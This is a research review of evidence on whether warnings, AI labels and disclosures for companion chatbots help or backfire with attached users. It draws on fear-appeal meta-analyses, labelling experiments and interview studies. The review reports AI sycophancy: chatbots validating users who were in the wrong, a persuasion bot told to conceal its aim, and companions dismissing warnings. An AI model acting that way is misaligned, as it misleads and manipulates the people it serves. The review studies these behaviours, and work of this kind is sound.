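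Attached users are more like the daily smokers, whose results are less informative. The study had only 125 daily smokers, about 60 in each group, so it would probably have missed anything smaller than a medium-sized effect (d of about 0.5). Their intention to smoke was also already so high that it could hardly have risen. A study of companion users could have the same problem. Someone who already talks to a chatbot for most of the evening has little room to use it more, so researchers who looked only for extra minutes might miss that the user had become more attached.

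### What the research on frightening messages says about backfire

Cigarette warnings are one kind of fear appeal, a message that tries to change people's minds by emphasising what could happen to them. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total, on topics including smoking, driving, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases. With attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined, people who saw a more frightening message ended up closer to its advice, on average, than the comparison group did (d = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The researchers concluded that "there are no identified circumstances under which they backfire".

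Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition, among those they examined, that reliably produces a backfire, but their results don't rule out backfires. The results varied far more between studies than chance would produce, and the published figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.45. If those effects are normally distributed around a mean of 0.29, about a quarter of them are below zero, though some of the variation surely comes from weak studies.

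One of those conditions is fairly close to an attached user's situation. The researchers analyzed separately the messages that asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning, or something they were committed to. When these messages mentioned death, the average effect was −0.11, but the interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could be negative, zero or mildly positive. When they didn't, the average was 0.48, from only six samples.

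The 18 samples behind the −0.11 are a mixture, and the ones that involve smokers or drink-drivers look worse than the rest:

| Who saw the message | People | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers not committed to quitting | 60 | −0.16 |
| Smokers committed to smoking | 60 | −0.55 |
| People committed to drink-driving, first study | 45 | −1.07 |
| People committed to drink-driving, second study, no delay | 25 | +0.12 |
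| People committed to drink-driving, second study, after a delay | 25 | −1.17 |

Weighted by size, these five average about −0.54, which would be a substantial backfire. That number is doubtful for several reasons. The samples contain only 215 people in total, and it is easy to find a pattern by picking five results out of 248 after seeing them. In the second drink-driving study, people with little commitment to drink-driving also moved the wrong way (−0.79), which a theory about commitment doesn't explain. The outcomes were all attitudes or intentions, so nobody knows whether these people went on to smoke or drink and drive more. But commitment distinguishes attached users from other users, and this small body of evidence leans towards a backfire, so the possibility deserves a proper test.

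Tannenbaum and colleagues also examined efficacy statements, which tell people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. The positive effect of messages without one contradicts the strongest version of the theory, which holds that frightening messages backfire if they lack an efficacy statement.

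Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used stricter inclusion criteria and found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. In those, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). They advise against threatening messages unless a pilot study shows that the campaign raises efficacy. The two meta-analyses disagree about whether fear does any good without efficacy. Peters and colleagues looked at the more relevant outcome but had far fewer studies. According to both, frightening people who feel helpless usually has a weak effect or none.

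Beyond a certain point, more fear doesn't seem to make messages more effective. In 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). Messages also worked about twice as well when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), as when they recommended something people had to keep doing (0.21). A user cutting down on an AI companion would have to keep doing it.

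Fear sometimes affects which advice people follow. Tannenbaum and colleagues include a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts in which the message recommended a one-off health check. The more frightening version made smokers much less likely to get checked (d = −1.57), while non-smokers hardly differed (−0.02). The experiment had 52 smokers, so the size of that effect is unreliable, but it makes sense that the people with most to fear would not want to find out. A warning that tells attached users to see a doctor about their dependence might deter them from going.

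### Drugs, alcohol and gambling

The best-known campaign that may have backfired is the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which was aimed chiefly at marijuana and on which the United States government spent nearly a billion dollars between 1998 and 2004. Robert Hornik and colleagues, who published the evaluation in 2008, started with a national sample of about 8,100 young people aged 9 to 18. They interviewed them at home up to four times between 1999 and 2004 and asked how often they had seen anti-drug advertisements. Most of their analyses found no effect. But at one stage, those who had seen more of the advertisements later had weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and thought that other people disapproved of it less. Those who reported seeing more advertisements in the third round of interviews were also more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth, though that result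 was only just statistically significant.

Nobody randomly assigned teenagers to see the advertisements, so those who remembered more of them may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The results are still troubling, because the campaign was large and expensive and the evaluation found no evidence that it worked. One possible explanation is that constant advertising against marijuana made it seem as if everyone was using it.

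The unfavourable result about starting marijuana concerns young people who hadn't used it before, so it provides little evidence about heavy users. If warnings about AI companions have the same effect, the people at risk would be users who are not yet attached. For example, telling every ChatGPT user about people falling in love with chatbots could make such attachment seem more normal than it is.

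There is much less evidence on people who already used the drug. Tannenbaum and colleagues include a 1974 study by Smart and Fejer of frightening messages about drugs. Among 249 marijuana users, the messages had a slightly unfavourable effect on intentions (−0.17), but this could easily have arisen by chance. The effect was close to zero among non-users (−0.05). A message about a drug the researchers had made up had a very large favourable effect (1.66). Presumably nobody had any experience of the invented drug, or friends who had taken it without coming to harm. Attached users have a lot of mostly pleasant experience with their companion, so they should respond more like the marijuana users.

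The clearest sign that alcohol warnings can backfire is still the finding that students drank more after a forceful message than after a milder one. But when the government liquor store in Whitehorse, Canada, put prominent health labels on bottles in 2017 and 2018, sales of the labelled drinks fell. Heavy drinkers buy a large share of all alcohol, so this is mildly reassuring about them, but sales records can't show whether some of them bought more. In gambling, Philip Newall and colleagues reported in 2022 that the British slogan "When the fun stops, stop" made no clear difference to how people bet in online experiments. Like the notices that companion apps now carry, the slogan is short, familiar and vague about the harm.

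### How AI companions differ from cigarettes

Most smokers already want to stop. In the sample Romer and colleagues studied, 70% wanted to quit "somewhat" or "a lot", and only 7% did not want to quit at all. A warning on a pack therefore reinforces a wish most smokers already have. Many users attached to AI companions don't want to cut down, so a warning will probably help them less and annoy them more. The small studies of committed smokers and drink-drivers suggest it could also backfire.

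The harm from smoking is also beyond serious dispute, whereas an honest warning about companions has to be tentative. A tentative warning is easier to dismiss, but it is also less frightening and less of a threat to users' freedom. Uncertainty about the harm therefore mostly makes a warning more likely to have no effect, and less likely to either work or backfire.

A warning about an AI companion may distress users more than a cigarette warning distresses smokers, because many attached users feel that their companion cares about them and may take the warning as an insult to a friend. That feeling also gives them a reason to defend the companion, much as frequent players defended violent games.

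The distress could then lead to more use, because attached users turn to the companion when they are upset. Smoking provides a partial test of this idea, since many smokers reach for a cigarette when they feel anxious. The picture warnings frightened smokers and still led to more quit attempts, so a warning can upset people without driving them back to the product. Companions differ from cigarettes, though, because a user can ask the companion about the warning, and a sycophantic one may agree that the warning is exaggerated.

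Smokers with picture warnings talked more about quitting and about the health risks, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that such conversations may strengthen a warning's effect. An attached user with few friends has fewer people to talk to about a warning, and may discuss it with the chatbot. Of all the differences from smoking, this one gives the strongest reason to expect a backfire, but studies of cigarette packs can't test it.

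Companion users who cut down also avoid the physical withdrawal from nicotine that convinces many smokers they can't quit. Warnings should therefore work better on companion users than on smokers, provided the users have other people to spend time with. Those who don't may still have low self-efficacy, because replacing a friend is harder than replacing cigarettes with nicotine patches. The smoking studies suggest that a warning would mostly leave these users' behaviour unchanged, though it might affect their mood.

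Finally, the notices now required by law call for much less than cigarette warnings, which imply that smokers should quit for good. The notices should therefore provoke less reactance, but they also give users less reason to change.

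## What do warnings and labels on chatbots change?

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI seems to barely change how they respond to it, partly because they already know. Telling them something new, for example that the chatbot has been instructed to change their mind, can substantially weaken its influence. On average, neither kind of message has backfired in the large randomised experiments so far, and the one unfavourable result comes from a study of 36 students. However, participants in these experiments had a single session with a chatbot they had no known bond with, so the results are much better evidence about labels than about attached users.

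### Labels that say a chatbot is an AI

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the kind of notice the new laws require. Their analysis covered 2,610 people from an online panel who had been in a dispute, for example about excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person discussed their own dispute with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers told the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. For three of the four groups, a banner stayed above the chat throughout.

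| Group | Banner |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| AI label | "This chatbot is AI, not human." |
| Sycophancy warning | A statement that the chatbot is AI, then "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | The same, plus a sentence saying that this harms people's relationships and well-being |

The AI label made no detectable difference to any of the ratings participants gave afterwards. They rated how much they trusted the chatbot, how objective and good its replies seemed, how understood and cared for they felt, and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. They also rated whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make amends or change.

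Failing to detect a difference is not the same as showing that there isn't one, since a small study could miss a large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, dealt with this problem directly. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults chat with an OpenAI model that argued for one of 60 policies. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. One group saw no label. Another saw a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person, followed by a banner that repeated this during the chat. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with the AI label. (A third group saw a fuller disclosure, described below.)

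Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether their results ruled out a meaningful difference between people who saw the label and people who didn't. Before collecting any data, they set the smallest meaningful difference at 3.7 points in either direction. After they adjusted for people's starting attitudes, the two groups differed by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The whole interval lies between −3.7 and 3.7, so they concluded that the label had practically no effect. A positive difference would mean that the label had made the chatbot more persuasive, so the upper end of the interval suggests that an average backfire of more than about 2 points is unlikely. Similar tests showed that the label barely changed how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

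Nearly everyone who saw the label (98%) remembered it. But 98% of the people who saw no label also knew they had been talking to an AI, and 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Prior knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, though. AI labels have also failed to reduce persuasion when people could easily have thought a human was responsible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling written arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and by Boissin and colleagues, who found that a conversation persuaded people about equally whether they thought their partner was an AI or a human. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers gave participants sycophantic advice, telling some that it came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Knowing it came from an AI did not protect people from its influence.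 People seem to judge a reply mostly by what it says.

These results suggest that reminding attached users that a chatbot isn't human, which most of them already know, will usually have no effect. The results are less informative about reminders that users have seen many times or that interrupt an intimate conversation.

### Warnings about sycophancy

The two more explicit banners in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues had some effect. The table shows effect sizes (d) compared with no label.

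| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

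These effects are small. With a d of −0.15, if one person who saw the warning and one who saw no label were chosen at random, the person who saw the warning would be less inclined to return about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Neither warning significantly changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them. Someone might trust the chatbot less and still come away convinced that they owe nobody an apology. Their results support a weaker version of this claim. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 and 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 by which they reduced perceived objectivity. The effect on perceived objectivity just reaches statistical significance, while the effect on belief in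 being right falls just short. The researchers had said in advance that they would accept "no meaningful effect" only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15. For belief in being right, the intervals extended to benefits of 0.19 and 0.20, so the results are inconclusive by that rule. There is firmer evidence that the warning that mentioned harms had no meaningful effect on repairing the conflict, since that interval excluded any benefit above 0.09.

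The same intervals give clearer evidence about backfire. At worst, the warnings made people feel more in the right by 0.03, or less willing to repair the conflict by 0.12. People who saw a warning also said they were less likely to return to the chatbot with similar questions, whereas reactance would predict that some of them would want it more. This was only a stated intention, and nobody recorded whether they came back.

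In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, Marvel and Ju (2026) similarly found that sycophantic chatbots can make people overconfident in political discussions and that warning labels did not reduce this overconfidence.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons a warning might change people's opinions of a chatbot but not its influence on them. The first is that sycophancy influences people through their feelings. A warning gives people a reason to think less of the chatbot, but they may be responding to feeling understood, which the warnings didn't change. This fits older research on flattery, which found that compliments affect people even when they recognise them as insincere. If this explanation is right, it should apply more strongly to attached users, who have felt understood for months.

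The second is that people don't think the warning applies to them. They may accept that a chatbot flatters its users but assume it agrees with them because they were in the right. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, the tendency of people to see others as more easily influenced than themselves. A banner about what the chatbot "may" do makes it easy to think this way.

The third possibility is that a warning makes people think they understand the chatbot better than they do, so they rely on it more. Only this possibility would make the warning backfire, and it has the least support here. Trust fell in the experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues cite two studies for the idea that overestimating one's understanding increases reliance, but in one of them, Estonian students who had read about ChatGPT's limits accepted less of its advice.

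### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw an intent disclosure. This was a card with the same AI label, followed by the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Participants could also read on the card which policy the chatbot would argue for, a quotation of its instructions, and that it would use facts and expert opinions. They also learned that the chatbot was instructed not to admit that it was trying to persuade anyone. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a shorter version remained on screen during the chat.

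Support for the policy then rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. This was 6.8 points less than with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure weakened the chatbot's influence on all 60 policies, and they found no sign that it worked better or worse for people who already supported the policy.

They argue that the disclosure worked because it told people something they didn't know. Earlier research on sponsored posts had suggested that a disclosure matters when it reveals a purpose people hadn't recognised, and adds little when the purpose is obvious. Participants in the British experiment rated how aware they had been that their partner was trying to persuade them, and of how it was doing so. The AI label did not raise this awareness, but the intent disclosure raised it by 0.7 points on a seven-point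 scale. The experiment can't show which piece of information mattered most. Learning that the chatbot would hide its purpose may have put people on guard more than learning what the purpose was.

The sycophancy warnings were also new information to many people, but they had a smaller effect. They described a general tendency, whereas the intent disclosure described what this chatbot would do in this conversation and supplied the evidence. The subjects also differed, and most people find it easier to change their mind about a tax policy than about whether they treated a friend badly.

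The disclosure made people more argumentative without making them very angry. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, they argued more in their heads (by 0.5 points out of 7), found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.6 points out of 7) and felt colder towards the chatbot (by 5 points out of 100). About 15.5% of them used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in their messages, roughly twice the share in the other groups. Average anger was between 1.7 and 1.9 out of 7 in every group. It was 0.13 points higher with the disclosure than with the AI label, which was the planned comparison, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.083). It was also 0.15 points higher than with no label, a difference that was just significant, so the disclosure may have increased anger slightly.

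In most research on reactance, people get angry at the warning and argue against it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, participants argued with the chatbot instead, which is what a disclosure about persuasion is supposed to encourage. The researchers asked participants how they felt while chatting, but not whether the disclosure had annoyed them. An attached user might instead be irritated with whoever wrote the disclosure.

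People who saw the intent disclosure also sent slightly more messages, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0 among those who saw no label, presumably because they stayed to argue. The disclosure was meant to reduce the chatbot's influence and it did, so it didn't backfire. But a company that wanted to reduce use would have seen a small increase instead. Something similar could happen if a user challenges their companion about a warning and the two spend the evening discussing it.

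In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) also weakened a chatbot's influence by telling people it was biased against their party. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump for Democrats or Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

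Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale when people saw no message, 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 points after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore cut ChatGPT's influence by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned the belief entirely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. A fourth group read that chatbots can be biased in no particular direction and that companies try to correct this. Both partisan warnings weakened ChatGPT's influence significantly more than this message did, so merely mentioning bias does not explain the effect.

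The stronger warning, much like the intent disclosure, made people write and argue more. People who saw it were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20) and trusted chatbots slightly less in general (d = −0.10). DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning led people to defend their political side.

If that is right, identity strengthened the warning by setting people against the chatbot. For attached users, it would probably weaken the warning, because they are likely to see the companion as on their side and an official or researcher who criticises it as the outsider.

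The experiment also shows that a warning can make people resist a chatbot's arguments and leave them worse informed. ChatGPT was arguing for the better-supported view, and Democrats and Republicans read contradictory claims about its bias, so at least one warning was misleading. Companions sometimes give good advice too, such as to see a doctor or call a sister. A warning that lowers trust in everything a companion says could make a user less likely to take that advice.

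### Do AI labels make people feel less heard?

The persuasion experiments are about what people believe, but attached users come to a companion mainly for comfort. A label could hurt them without changing what they believe if it made that comfort feel hollow.

Some evidence suggests that labeling a reply as AI-written can change how people feel about it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned an AI had written the reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) reported that people choose to receive empathy from a human even though they rate an AI's empathy more highly. Evidently people care who is responding as well as how good the response is.

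Other experiments have found no such drawback. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated relationship advice written by a human or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. They rated the AI's advice as better and more empathic on most measures, whatever the label said. But 31% failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so the researchers suspected that many had not taken in the label. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues avoids this weakness because the banner stayed on screen while people discussed their own problems. The AI label made no significant difference to whether those people felt understood and cared for.

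These results may differ because people held different beliefs before they saw the labels. Someone who receives a kind message from an unknown writer may assume that a person took the trouble to write it and be disappointed to learn otherwise, whereas someone who opens a chatbot doesn't make that assumption. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two situations directly, but it fits the finding that almost everyone in the British study recognised the chatbot without a label.

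Chatbots can provide considerable comfort, which a label could reduce. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of emotional support after verbal harassment, people felt more heard (d = 0.82) and more able to cope (d = 1.15) after reading a chatbot's reply than after reading a human expert's. If a label removed even a quarter of the difference in feeling heard, the loss would be larger than any effect the sycophancy warnings had on trust. The existing evidence suggests that a plain AI label won't cause such a loss among people who know they are using a chatbot. But none of these experiments tested a label that denies the companion has feelings, like the longer notice in the New York bill.

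### Short lessons about chatbots

Longer explanations have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or a longer text on how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

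| | Brief description | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected a correct suggestion | 19% | 37% |
| Made either mistake, across all puzzles | 37.5% | 43% |

The longer text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong suggestions, but it significantly increased how often they rejected correct ones. They seem to have become more suspicious of ChatGPT without getting better at spotting its mistakes. If the aim was to help students judge when to trust ChatGPT, which the last row measures, the text backfired in this sample. But only 36 students took part, so the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, which leaves out those who would skip a warning in real life.

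Earlier tests had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru describe one in which reminders to check an AI's answers reduced both kinds of mistake, and another in which a five-minute text did the same. In a third, a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data made people less likely to follow its bad advice. A warning about when a system fails is more useful than a general one because people then know which answers to doubt.

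Practice may help more than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they tried out prompts, judged the answers and revised their questions. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among pupils who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Workshop pupils were only slightly less likely to accept the good prompts, so they may have learned to be selective, but the test for this selectivity was not statistically significant.

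Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the 116 who remained may have differed in other ways. The workshop also taught pupils to get better answers to science questions and did not cover sycophancy. Attached users have a different problem from pupils who write bad prompts, because the companion usually gives them the answers they hoped for.

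### What these averages could hide

None of these experiments measured attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with AI, but do not report whether the warnings' effect varied with familiarity. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest by measuring trust in AI, and found no evidence that their warnings had a different effect on people who trusted it more. That is mildly reassuring, but trusting a chatbot's facts is different from caring about it, and many attached users doubt what their companion tells them.

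Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested no warning in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, but they did split their results by prior AI use. AI advice generally brought people's views closer together, more so among frequent AI users. So the effect of a conversation can depend on a person's history with AI, and the effect of a warning might too.

An opposite reaction among attached users could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose 5% of participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues were attached to a chatbot, and the sycophancy warning raised their inclination to return by half a standard deviation. The overall effect would still be the reported −0.15 if everyone else's inclination fell by 0.18. Each group would contain about 33 attached users. Even if the researchers had identified these users in advance, they would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the reversal.

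Participants also had little to lose, because they had just met the chatbot and knew the conversation would soon end. They also had a financial reason to finish. In the British experiment, they had to complete two rounds of chat before moving on, and about 8% of those who saw a label or disclosure dropped out, not significantly more than among the others. A user at home can close the notice, switch to another app or ask the companion whether the warning is true. None of the experiments measured loneliness or grief. The nearest measure is enjoyment of the chat in the British study, which averaged 64 out of 100 with the intent disclosure and 67 and 68 in the other two groups.

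Longer trials are possible. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment that assigned people to either chat with Replika or play games for three weeks, to see how regular use affected their social lives. Researchers could add a warning halfway through such a trial and record what people do afterwards. But three weeks may be too short for most people to form a strong bond, so a trial of new users could miss how people who have had a companion for years would react.

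## How do attached users respond to reminders, criticism and stigma?

Attached users often say that it hurts when a companion reminds them it is an AI, and many hide the relationship from people who might disapprove. There is little sign that reminders or criticism make them more attached or make them leave for good. The evidence comes almost entirely from interviews and forum posts. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people who already have an AI companion to see a warning or not, so nobody knows how often a warning would cause the reactions these users describe.

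### The argument that reminders are risky

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo made the best-known case against reminders in February 2026. Their article in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which The Independent reports under the title "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky", is an opinion piece and not a trial. The argument has five steps:

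1. People with AI companions already know that the companion is not human.
2. Knowing this makes it easier to confide in the companion, because a machine will not judge them or gossip.
3. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could deepen the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent.
4. A reminder may also sadden people who have nobody else to talk to.
5. In the worst case, it may lead a vulnerable user to think of suicide as a way to "join" the companion.

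Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that she would prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are, but she objects to repeated reminders for people who chose to talk to a chatbot.

### Could a reminder deepen attachment?

There is strong evidence that most users already know their companion is an AI. Laestadius told Kokal that she and Campos-Castillo had studied Replika users who formed long friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was an AI. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Some members wrote that their partner was only code and, in the next sentence, that they loved it.

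Teenagers seem to be similar. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) selected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, out of an initial 895,600 posts in 260 Reddit communities. Most of the selected posts were probably by teenagers. One person felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that knowing a chatbot was not real did not prevent guilt, grief or distress.

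The study used a language model to guess which posts came from teenagers, and its search favored posts that mentioned both attachment and distress, so it can't show how common these feelings are. It also can't show whether knowing that a companion isn't a person eases these feelings, because it has no comparison with users who think their companion is one. It does show that someone can grieve for a chatbot while knowing it isn't a person.

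Some evidence also suggests that people confide in chatbots because chatbots are not human. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who had a romantic relationship with an AI. One woman did not like telling other people how she had been hurt, but with an AI, she said, "You don't worry that it might think badly of you." One man had told his girlfriend things that then spread among his friends. He felt safer telling his AI companion because he thought his secrets would mean nothing to a big company.

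However, these people were acting on what they already knew, that they were talking to an AI. A reminder could make them confide more only by bringing that fact back to mind, which is possible because people can know something without thinking about it. The man who distrusted his friends also said that it felt "really bad to suddenly realize, in the middle of the conversation" that he was talking to an AI. But he did not say that he then confided more, and the same realization could just as easily make someone close the app.

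The evidence for the next step, that confiding increases attachment, comes mainly from research on human relationships. Chatbot users who confide more also tend to be more attached, but attachment may also lead people to confide more. Even if every step holds, the overall effect could be small. Suppose a reminder increased confiding by 0.2 standard deviations, and each extra standard deviation of confiding increased attachment by 0.3 standard deviations. Attachment would then rise by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small for most studies to detect.

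One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, comes closest to describing the whole process of a reminder backfiring. This person regularly asked a companion called Wren about the code behind its answers, and said that hearing about it "Only made my feelings stronger, weirdly." But the member chose to ask, enjoyed the answers and found them grounding, so the experience differs from getting a compulsory notice in the middle of a conversation. If the goal of reminders is informed choice, this user also met it, because they knew that code produced the companion's answers.

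### Could a reminder cause distress?

Interviews support this more directly. Chen and Hiniker report that participants often found reminders frustrating and experienced them as a break in the relationship. When one woman told her companion that she loved it, it gently turned her down for three or four days, saying things like "You should love someone in the real world." The refusals did not change what she did. She told it to stop because it was hurting her, and eventually it agreed to be with her.

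Laestadius and Kokal described similar cases. In Laestadius's research on Replika, users were most distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically or broke the illusion, and some said they had felt suicidal afterwards. Both cases involve a companion that stops acting like itself, so they are much weaker evidence about the notices that New York requires, which can appear outside the conversation without changing the companion's personality.

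Another set of interviews suggests that this difference matters to users. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, spoke to 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. One told ChatGPT about a feeling and got a reply in a noticeably different tone, with a blue badge at the bottom. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the user said, comparing the change to a punishment. Another preferred the static banners in Google's Gemini, which added a disclaimer without changing how the chatbot talked. This is one person's preference, but it is consistent with the label experiments, in which a banner did not make people feel less cared for.

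The effect of a reminder may also depend on when it appears. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* says that a reminder is more likely to hurt someone who is talking about loneliness than someone in a less emotional conversation. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed chats donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. They found at least one possible sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. A notice shown at random would therefore usually miss such messages. A notice shown after three hours of chatting might not, because people may talk for longest when they are upset.

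### The worry about suicide

The most serious claim is that a reminder could lead someone to seek death to be with the companion. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide said in their final message that they wanted to join the chatbot in its reality. According to Higley, she also cites news coverage of two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. She acknowledges that it is unclear whether an interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both.

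Some attached users think they might be able to share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death. In Chen and Hiniker's study, 4 of the 16 participants wondered about this or firmly believed it. One man regarded his companion as a god and expected to go to her when he died. Another heard a noise on his way home one night and looked around for a long time, thinking she might have come to find him. Even if the 16 were a random sample, the share of attached users with such thoughts could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

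Some users hold beliefs that would make a reminder dangerous, but there is no evidence that a reminder has caused anyone to act on them. No published account describes someone becoming suicidal because of a reminder. The possibility still deserves attention, because millions of people will see these reminders and even a rare reaction could lead to deaths.

Ordinary studies are also too small to rule out an increase in suicidal crises. If 1 attached user in 1,000 had a suicidal crisis in a given month, and reminders doubled that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Laestadius told Kokal that researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for work with people in crisis, and that the chatbot companies hold most of the relevant data. She wants the companies to share it and to commit in advance to publishing the findings,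 whatever they are.

### Users who are wrong about their companion

The best reply to Laestadius and Campos-Castillo is that some users do not fully know what they are talking to, or know it only some of the time. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that when he was depressed, "I start thinking that he's a real person". Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to classify forum posts, and it labelled 4.6% of them as showing signs of losing touch with reality. That figure is rough, because agreement between its labels and a second model's was only moderate across the classifications as a whole. One person in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat.

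An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for chatbots to remind users frequently during conversations that they are talking to an AI with clear limits, to stop going along with delusions, and to direct people at risk to human help. Laestadius would instead pause some reminders at emotional moments. The question is hard to settle in cases like that of the man who believes in his companion only when he is depressed, because that is when he most needs the reminder and when it is most likely to hurt him.

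Laestadius accepts part of this reply. She told Kokal that people can know something is not human and "still maybe feel like it's still a bit sentient", and that policymakers have not dealt with this. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how varied such views are. The researchers asked 30 people from a Chinese-language community how they would describe their relationship with an AI partner. The lengths in the table are medians calculated from the paper's details about each person.

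| Description of the relationship | People | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | 12 | 4 months |
| Both virtual and real | 6 | 8 months |
| Changing from virtual to real | 8 | 16.5 months |
| Real | 4 | 10.5 months |

Relationships may come to feel more real as they go on, or people who see the relationship as virtual may leave sooner, so that few of them remain after a year. Either way, someone who calls a relationship real may only mean that the feelings and the time together are real, without claiming that the partner is human.

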